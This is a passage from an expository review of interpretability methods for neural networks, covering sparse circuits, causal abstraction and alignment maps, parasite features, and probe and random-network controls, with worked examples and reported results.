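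Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, because chips multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. Rudin's evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy comes mostly from tables with meaningful features, and for language models the trade-off so far looks real.

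### Explaining one weight at a time

Finding a circuit requires choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether a single non-zero weight has a short description that holds over all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From those passages, a language model generated up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters.

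To score a function, the researchers first measure how much the loss rises when they remove the weight everywhere. They then keep the weight only where the function returns "true" and call the share of the rise that this avoids the recovery. The inverse is the share avoided by keeping the weight only where the function returns "false". Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it at the "true" positions reduces the rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it at the "false" positions reduces the rise to 0.00038, the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns "true" at no more than half of all positions.

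The tests covered two sparse models and two dense ones. Drori had trained one sparse and one dense model with the same architecture on simple stories, so those two can be compared directly. Pythia-70M, an ordinary pretrained model, served as a dense control.

| Model | Passed on the text used to find the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
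| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column matters most because the search tries so many functions that some will fit by luck. That column supports a clear difference between sparse and dense models, though its rates are lower than the 12% to 31% in the paper's abstract. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the models.

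The size of a weight's effect may confound the comparison. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the weight's score is noisy and the weight is more likely to fail even if it has a clear role. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

Most of the successful functions check for particular tokens. For example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from", and a neuron that responds to numbers has separate input weights for numbers with one, two and three digits. These functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as trivially interpretable, which lets them conclude that most weights in a sparse model have explanations. That would be true of any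 model with 99% zeros, even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights.

### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

A sparse network's circuit is direct evidence only about that network. A dense network trained on the same text may solve the task differently, especially since the sparsity restriction makes some solutions harder to implement than others. In an online comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the approach, but says his team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

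There is some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. They tend to find the same tokens hard to predict, with a correlation about as high as that between dense models trained from different random seeds. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. We would expect this if dense models average over brackets too, but other methods of tracking depth could also fail on long lists.

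Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model more directly to an existing dense one by using bridges. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with translators that convert between its activations and those of the four-layer dense model. Before every attention block and MLP, one translator converts dense activations to sparse ones and another does the reverse. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs inputs partly through one model and partly through the other, and penalises any change from the dense model's output.

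They then picked a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes. They calculated how the channel's activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, translated that change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel so that a line ending in "return True" would look like one ending in "while True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

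These two tests show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with the sparse model's neurons and connections, because a different circuit could write the same information to the same direction. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

An accurate set of bridges would show more than two successful edits do. If sparse layers could replace dense ones without changing the output on a wide range of inputs, each sparse layer would be a good surrogate for the corresponding dense layer. The models have eight attention blocks and MLPs in total, so there are 256 ways to mix them, and training covers only those that switch once. Testing the others would show whether small errors add up. Even perfect agreement between layers would not show how the dense model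 computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's.

Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, because bridging an entire frontier model would take far too much compute. Like any surrogate, the sparse model could then be trusted only on inputs like those used to train it.

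## Maps between a network and an algorithm

A bridge translates between the activations of two networks. Researchers can also translate between a network's activations and the variables of a hand-written algorithm, to test whether the network carries out the algorithm's steps. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, treats the network as a detailed causal model and the algorithm as a simple one. The algorithm explains the network if setting a variable in the algorithm changes its output in the same way that setting the corresponding activations changes the network's output.

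Write *L* for the network and *H* for the algorithm. A function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention *i* that has a translation, where Run gives the values of all variables after the intervention. A surrogate has to match the network only when nobody intervenes, so causal abstraction is a much harder test to pass, provided something limits the choice of τ.

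### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the simplest version, the four objects are bits.

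The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B₁* is 1 if the first two bits are equal and 0 otherwise, and *B₂* is defined the same way for the last two. The output *C* is 1 if *B₁* and *B₂* are equal and 0 otherwise. This comparison of two bits is called XNOR. *C* is 1 exactly when the four bits contain an even number of ones, so the algorithm computes parity with the two outputs swapped.

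The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

If the first two bits are equal, *h₁* and *h₂* are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1. The sum *p* = *h₁* + *h₂* is therefore 1 when the first pair differs, and *q* = *h₃* + *h₄* is 1 when the second pair differs. The second hidden layer computes *p*, *q* and the two halves of their absolute difference, and the output is

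$$y=\max\big(0,\ |p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So *C* is 1 when *y* is 0. To get from the network to the algorithm, we ignore the second hidden layer, treat *h₁* and *h₂* as a single variable, and reduce its values to "equal" and "unequal". We do the same for *h₃* and *h₄*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every alignment of this kind breaks down into the same three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

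We test the alignment with interchange interventions. We run the network on one input, the base, but give some of its neurons the values they have on another input, the source. Suppose the base is 0000 and the source is 1000, and we swap *B₁*. In the algorithm, *B₁* becomes 0 and *B₂* stays at 1, so *C* is 0. In the network, *h₁* and *h₂* become 1 and 0, so *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and *y* is 0.01, which also means that *C* is 0.

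With sixteen inputs, there are 256 such tests for each variable and 4,096 for swapping both at once. The network passes all of them, because its output depends on the first hidden layer only through *p* and *q*.

An algorithm can fail this test even if its output is always right. On four bits, a left-to-right program like the one MIPS found for parity needs a variable *S* for whether the first three bits contain an odd number of ones. *S* is 0 for the input 0000 and 1 for 0011, but every hidden neuron in the network is 0 for both inputs, so no re-expression of the hidden layers can represent *S*.

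### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons, whereas in trained networks variables usually share them.

A small example in *Causal Abstraction* illustrates the difficulty. A network has to output 1 if two bits are both 1, but its two hidden neurons store the bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. The input (1, 1) gives activations of about (1.28, 0.60), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). If the base is (0, 1) and we take the first bit from the source (1, 1), both bits are 1, so the output should be 1. But swapping the first neuron gives (1.28, 0.94), which no input produces. The network checks whether the bits add up to exactly 2, and here the sum is 2.20, so it outputs 0. The output is correct if we instead rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and then undo the rotation.

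Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and others developed, learns such a re-expression from data. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates will stand for each of the algorithm's variables. The method then trains an alignment map φ, which must be invertible. For each pair of a base and a source, it computes

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\text{chosen coordinates of }\varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{other coordinates of }\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

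and runs the rest of the network on *h′*. The algorithm undergoes the matching intervention. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the two outputs agree as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new pairs of base and source inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA on such pairs is the network's ordinary accuracy.

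In the original experiments, the researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs of objects. They found no sets of neurons that matched *B₁* and *B₂*, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal both variables. Most later work has also used rotations or similar linear maps, which fits the linear representation hypothesis. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, so restricting φ to linear maps is a separate choice of class.

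### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens without that limit. Take any network and any algorithm for the same task. If five assumptions hold, some alignment map makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly, under every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, and of digital images.
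2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some vector of activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The XNOR network breaks the second assumption because the inputs 0000 and 0011 give the same activations. This is why the network could rule out the left-to-right program. Larger networks probably meet the assumption more often. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets it with probability 1 if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

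The four-bit task can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a larger network solves this task and has different hidden activations for each of the sixteen inputs. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary, so 1000 is number 8. We then choose a map φ that gives the activations for input *k* the code (*k*, *k*). The first coordinate will stand for some variable *V* of the algorithm, and the second is the spare. Since *k* identifies the input, we can look up the value of *V* on that input.

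Swapping the first coordinate, with 0000 as the base and 1000 as the source, gives the code (8, 0). No input has this code, so we can still choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The code contains all we need to run the algorithm, because *V* comes from input 8 and everything else comes from input 0. We compute the algorithm's output and let φ⁻¹ return any activations from which the rest of the network produces that output.

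There are 240 such mixed codes, and each needs its own activations so that φ stays invertible. There are always enough activations because a network is continuous. If a vector of activations clearly produces an output, infinitely many nearby vectors produce the same output. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It also works for infinite lists of inputs, since a space of real numbers has more points than any list.

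The construction does not depend on what *V* means. It works whether *V* is *B₁*, the left-to-right variable *S*, or a record of whether the first and last bits agree. The map stores the 240 choices, which amount to a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to solve the task, represent different inputs differently and be able to give either output.

The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map. The map in the proof need not be continuous, and building it requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. They ran experiments to see what a map can learn from a limited sample.

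### Powerful maps in practice

The first experiments used the task with two pairs again, but each object was a list of four real numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons solved it with over 99% accuracy. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to match a set of neurons. The linear map rotates or reflects the activations, which requires learning 120 numbers for 16 neurons. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

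They tested two versions of the pairwise algorithm, one that computes both *B₁* and *B₂* and one that computes only *B₁* before the final step. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, which would naturally suggest that the network has combined the two comparisons by then. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested this.

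They also applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex map, IIA for the pairwise algorithm exceeded 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps scored lower on the random network, and their scores rose as the network was trained.

A third algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step, did not fit. IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, about what guessing between two outputs would give. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too. Further tests suggested that the hidden activations do contain the first object but that the reversible network was too small to use it. The variable is a list of numbers instead of a yes or no, which probably makes the map harder to learn.

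The other experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet a non-linear map on the middle layer reached an IIA of 100% for models of every size when their weights were random. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, making it harder for the map to extract the information in them.

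A random network doesn't solve the task, so it breaks the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it. It can still get a perfect score because almost every test combines two different inputs. The swap then changes the coordinates, and φ⁻¹ can return activations that happen to make the random network output the right name. If the base and the source were the same sentence, the swap would change nothing and the network would output its original wrong answer.

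The largest model shows how the score depends on the map during training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
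| Linear | rises with the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect at the end |

Sutter and colleagues also trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. IIA on the new names was low. The map had apparently learned how to make the network produce particular names rather than how the network tells one position from another. This result is much stronger evidence against the alignment than the 100% IIA was for it.

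### The dilemma

These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who considers only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but one who allows any map can find almost any variable in almost any network.

Some networks store variables in ways that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence in the vector's length. If the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along one line, so no linear map could give each place in the sequence its own coordinates. They knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable was non-linear in this way, although some features, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension.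 Researchers can also find spurious variables with linear maps, so restricting the class does not remove every false match.

The training curves give some support for the linear restriction. The linear map succeeded only as the largest model learned the task, whereas the eight-layer map succeeded whether or not the model had learned anything. A score that rises with the network's ability is more likely to reflect something about the network. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have been doing part of the task.

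One could accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a simpler map, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up. Researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and never settled how complex a probe may be. Reporting IIA for several sizes of map at least shows how the score depends on the map's size. In the largest Pythia model, the simplest map that worked became simpler as training went on, which a single score would not have shown.

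Sutter and colleagues advise choosing the class of maps case by case. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly. As with linear surrogates, that reason has to come from outside the method.

### Does every system carry out every computation?

Philosophers argued about a similar problem long before it arose for neural networks. According to an early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's successive states to those of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition makes computing something trivial.

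The two-state automaton for parity shows why. When it reads 10110, it goes through the states even, odd, odd, even, odd, odd. A rock that warms up in the sun also goes through a series of physical states. We can pick six of them, label them in that order, and conclude that the rock has computed the parity of 10110. With other labels, we could conclude that the same rock had carried out a different computation.

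David Chalmers replied that the theory needs stricter conditions. In his account, a computation's states have several components, like the variables of a program. A system carries out the computation only if we can divide it into parts that correspond to these components and affect one another as the components do. The labels on the rock fail this test because they apply to the rock's state as a whole and don't specify what would have happened if the fourth bit had been 0.

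Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's conditions precise. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, the theorem about alignment maps is then an even stronger triviality argument than the old ones. After the re-expression, the network has a separate part for each variable, and these parts respond correctly to interventions. The conditions exclude nothing because they don't limit what may count as a part.

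Their paper contains a simple case where the result seems wrong. Imagine a circuit that solves the four-bit task in a single step, from all four bits at once. Call its answer *D₂*. The circuit also compares the first two bits and stores the result as *D₁*, which it never uses. Now *D₁* equals *B₁*, and *D₂* is 1 when *B₁* and *B₂* are equal. We can therefore recover *B₂* by comparing *D₁* with *D₂*:

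$$B_2 = 1-D_1-D_2+2D_1D_2$$

Under an invertible translation from (*D₁*, *D₂*) to (*B₁*, *B₂*), the one-step circuit counts as carrying out the pairwise algorithm. This match is artificial, because setting *B₁* to 1 requires fixing *D₁* at 1 and also replacing the rule for *D₂* with one that compares only the last two bits. The translation contains a product, so allowing only linear maps would exclude it.

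### Accepting the theorem and asking for more

Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept the formal conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they are willing to permit every translation. This is because they think that explaining something causally means saying what would have happened under other conditions and how one could control it. An alignment map does this even if it is very complicated, because for every question about the algorithm's variables, some operation on the network gives the right answer, and one can set each variable without disturbing the others.

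They deny that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to understand only one fixed network on one fully specified set of inputs. But in practice, we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. We may also want to know how the system will change with further training. Most tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list all their inputs.

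Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this with the pairwise algorithm. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the explanation predicts that she will succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction requires that whatever stands for *B₂* in her mind also take the right value for arrows. We have reason to expect this if our mapping follows how her mind works, but not if we contrived it to fit shapes and faces.

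Some evidence supports this link between linear maps and prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two amounts, and the variants gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The failure of the non-linear maps on new names is also consistent with the link.

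They also consider whether the idea of representation could narrow the class of maps. On the account they use, part of a system represents a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the pairwise algorithm, *B₂* meets all three conditions. For instance, if the last two bits are equal and someone sets *B₂* to 0, *B₂* misrepresents them, which makes the output wrong.

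Suppose a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly but treats one unequal pair as equal. A more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that pair, fits the network exactly, and according to that algorithm the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler one may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the odd answer as something to correct.

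Representation mainly constrains the choice of algorithm. It doesn't narrow the class of maps if what a part represents depends only on its causal role, because every successful alignment map assigns causal roles. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that representation in this thin sense is not enough for explanation, and that we also need to know how the system learns and generalises.

Their case against contrived maps is harder to make because such maps are not always hard to find. They read the experiments by Sutter and colleagues as showing that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks learned near-perfect maps for the pairwise algorithm and for indirect object identification. Difficulty of learning is therefore not enough to exclude the unwanted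 maps.

Generalisation is a better criterion, though the range has to be stated. The non-linear maps for Pythia worked on new test examples as long as the names were familiar, and a researcher who had tested nothing else would have accepted them. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and from one task to another, and they don't propose a general rule for which maps to permit.

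## Checking whether a finding comes from the network or from the class

Narrowing the class of alignment maps removes many false matches, but more than one explanation can still fit, and an explanation that fits can still be false. Both problems occur with small circuits and with linear maps.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to try every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 and so equals their parity.

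They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate that each remaining neuron could stand for. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two bits, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if only 0 counts as "false", and AND if only 2 counts as "true". Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons have readings that fit it.

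The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, such as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" or "one bit is 1 and the other is 0". It then looked for sets of neurons that could stand for the formula's intermediate steps, and accepted only alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

In this one network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect alignments split between just two formulas. That search matched variables to sets of neurons without transforming the activations, so the number of alignments can't be due to powerful alignment maps.

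Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations, among networks that had any, rose with network size from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

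A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, was too big for a full search. A search limited to its last few layers, which have three neurons each, found 3,209 circuits. Each of these also forms a circuit for the full task when joined to all the earlier layers.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with one superfluous neuron counts as a rival to the same circuit without it, and an algorithm counts twice if it fits two sets of neurons. But preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. Such a test ruled out the one-node circuits in the earlier example with two copies of a single bit, and would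 probably rule out some of these circuits too.

### Parasite features

Four of the researchers who proved the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps have since found a problem with linear ones. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an invented grammar rule that makes verbs singular when the subject is a man and plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. Suppose we give the model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but has no outgoing connections and so can't affect any output.

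Let *g* be this neuron's value. Let *v* be the model's position along the direction that determines the number of the verb, with a plural verb when *v* is above 0. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so suppose that *v* is −5 for both. An alignment map can re-express (*g*, *v*) as (*g*, *v* − 4*g*), which is linear and invertible. To test the rule, we take the first coordinate from the source and keep the second from the base:

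| | *g* | *v* − 4*g* | *v* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | −5 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −9 | −5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 1 | −1 | 3 | are |

Changing *g* while holding *v* − 4*g* fixed also changes *v*. When the base and source are reversed, *v* becomes −13 and the verb stays singular, as the rule requires. The rule therefore passes every test that swaps one gender for the other. It fails if the base and source are both women, because the swap then changes nothing and the model still outputs "is".

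Sutter and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Ordinary language models often have a direction that separates inputs by gender, even though they have no inert gender neuron.

The factor 4 in this example could be almost any number above 2.5, because a swap between genders has to move *v* by more than 5 and the two values of *g* are 2 apart. If *g* varies by up to 0.1 around −1 and 1, any factor from 3 to 24 works, since the factor must also be small enough that a swap between two women doesn't change the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart, compared with their distances along the steering direction.

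A rotation can't amplify a difference in this way. Here, it could move *v* by at most 1, from −5 to −4, so the verb would stay singular. But if *v* started at −0.5, a rotation would be enough to make the verb plural. A second theorem gives the stricter conditions under which rotations also produce parasite features.

### Gender, verbs and carried digits

Sutter and colleagues searched for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. For the invented grammar rule, they trained maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs.

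In Pythia-1B, these maps let the subject's gender control the verb more strongly than rotations did. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, another language model, swapping with one of these maps made the intended verb about 17 times as likely relative to the alternative, while swapping with a rotation made it about 8 times as likely. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, so rotations may have found parasite features there too.

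Unlike the gender rule, the algorithm in the second experiment is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A published benchmark suggests that it might add the ones digits and the tens digits separately and record in a variable whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we copy the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

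Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, seemed to find it and also worked on 1,000 new pairs. Tests without a real swap can expose a false match for the gender rule, but not here, because Llama already gives the right sums.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this match is also a parasite:

- They could train maps with which the same difference in carrying changed the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every one of these maps was at least 96.6% accurate, although a carry has no reason to add, say, 7.
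- When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, Llama's accuracy was still 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof.
- They moved activations to points all over the plane spanned by these dimensions and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other.

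For comparison, the same kind of plot for genuine subject-verb agreement showed singular and plural subjects inside the regions where the model produces the matching verbs. This is expected if the model uses the direction that separates singular from plural subjects.

The last comparison is part of a proposed test of whether two directions are independent. One sign of independence is that the directions concern unrelated things, like gender and the number of a verb. Another is that moving along the separating direction doesn't change the threshold on the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues consider these signs generally sufficient for independence, but not necessary. Only the second sign is available for addition, because carrying does matter to a sum. The result also applies only to layer 20, where they ran these tests. Llama might use a carry in an earlier layer, or represent it non-linearly.

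### Control tasks for probes

An accurate probe might read a property off a network's activations, or it might learn the task itself. To tell these cases apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on a second task that the network can't have learned.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all contexts, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition everywhere it appears. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

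| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons could have achieved most of its score by memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't help. The large probe's selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

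The control also affects conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come only from making individual words easier to recognise rather than from representing parts of speech better.

A control task must preserve the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when transplanted into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than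 on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that its parity probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes, whose labels came from other strings, stayed at about 50%. Memorising such labels doesn't help with new strings, so this control mainly detects shortcuts such as position and is a poor measure of how much a probe can memorise.

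Some researchers doubt that selectivity measures the right thing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the network scored 74.48% on a control task. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, since activations identify the word and the word determines the label.

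*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that counts the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a long description scores badly even if it is accurate. Neither measure can show that the network uses the property, because testing that requires interventions.

### Random networks

Another control is to run the method on the same task with a random network in place of the trained one. If the method does equally well, its score isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Alignment maps did equally well on untrained Pythia models, and one common way of judging sparse autoencoders also fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

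Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of each model. For some versions, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix. Other versions had the model's weights from before training. As a further control, they fed random noise to the trained model, so that a word got a different vector each time it appeared.

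To score a feature, a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description of it. It then receives passages with some words marked and decides, from the description alone, whether the marks show where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder this way. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

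A short calculation suggests why a random network can have describable features. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* lists how active each direction is and consists mostly of zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\cdot\text{noise}$$

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can search for the same sparse pattern. Language is sparse in this sense because any particular word is absent from most positions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

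The descriptions of these features may be correct, since a feature that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They found that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained networks, but not in those of random networks.

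They therefore reject the score as sufficient evidence, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained networks. The data also affect how demanding this control is. They cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A concept such as a knight fork may not appear as a sparse pattern in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to carry from the input into its activations.

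### Planting the answer

Running a method on a random network shows what it outputs when the network has learned nothing. Researchers can test whether the method finds the right explanation only on a network or dataset whose explanation they already know.

In one such test, Heap and colleagues generated data from known directions, with only a few active at a time. Autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly if they had enough features and a sparsity penalty within a certain range. But these data fit an autoencoder's assumptions by design, so the result doesn't show that a language model's activations do too.

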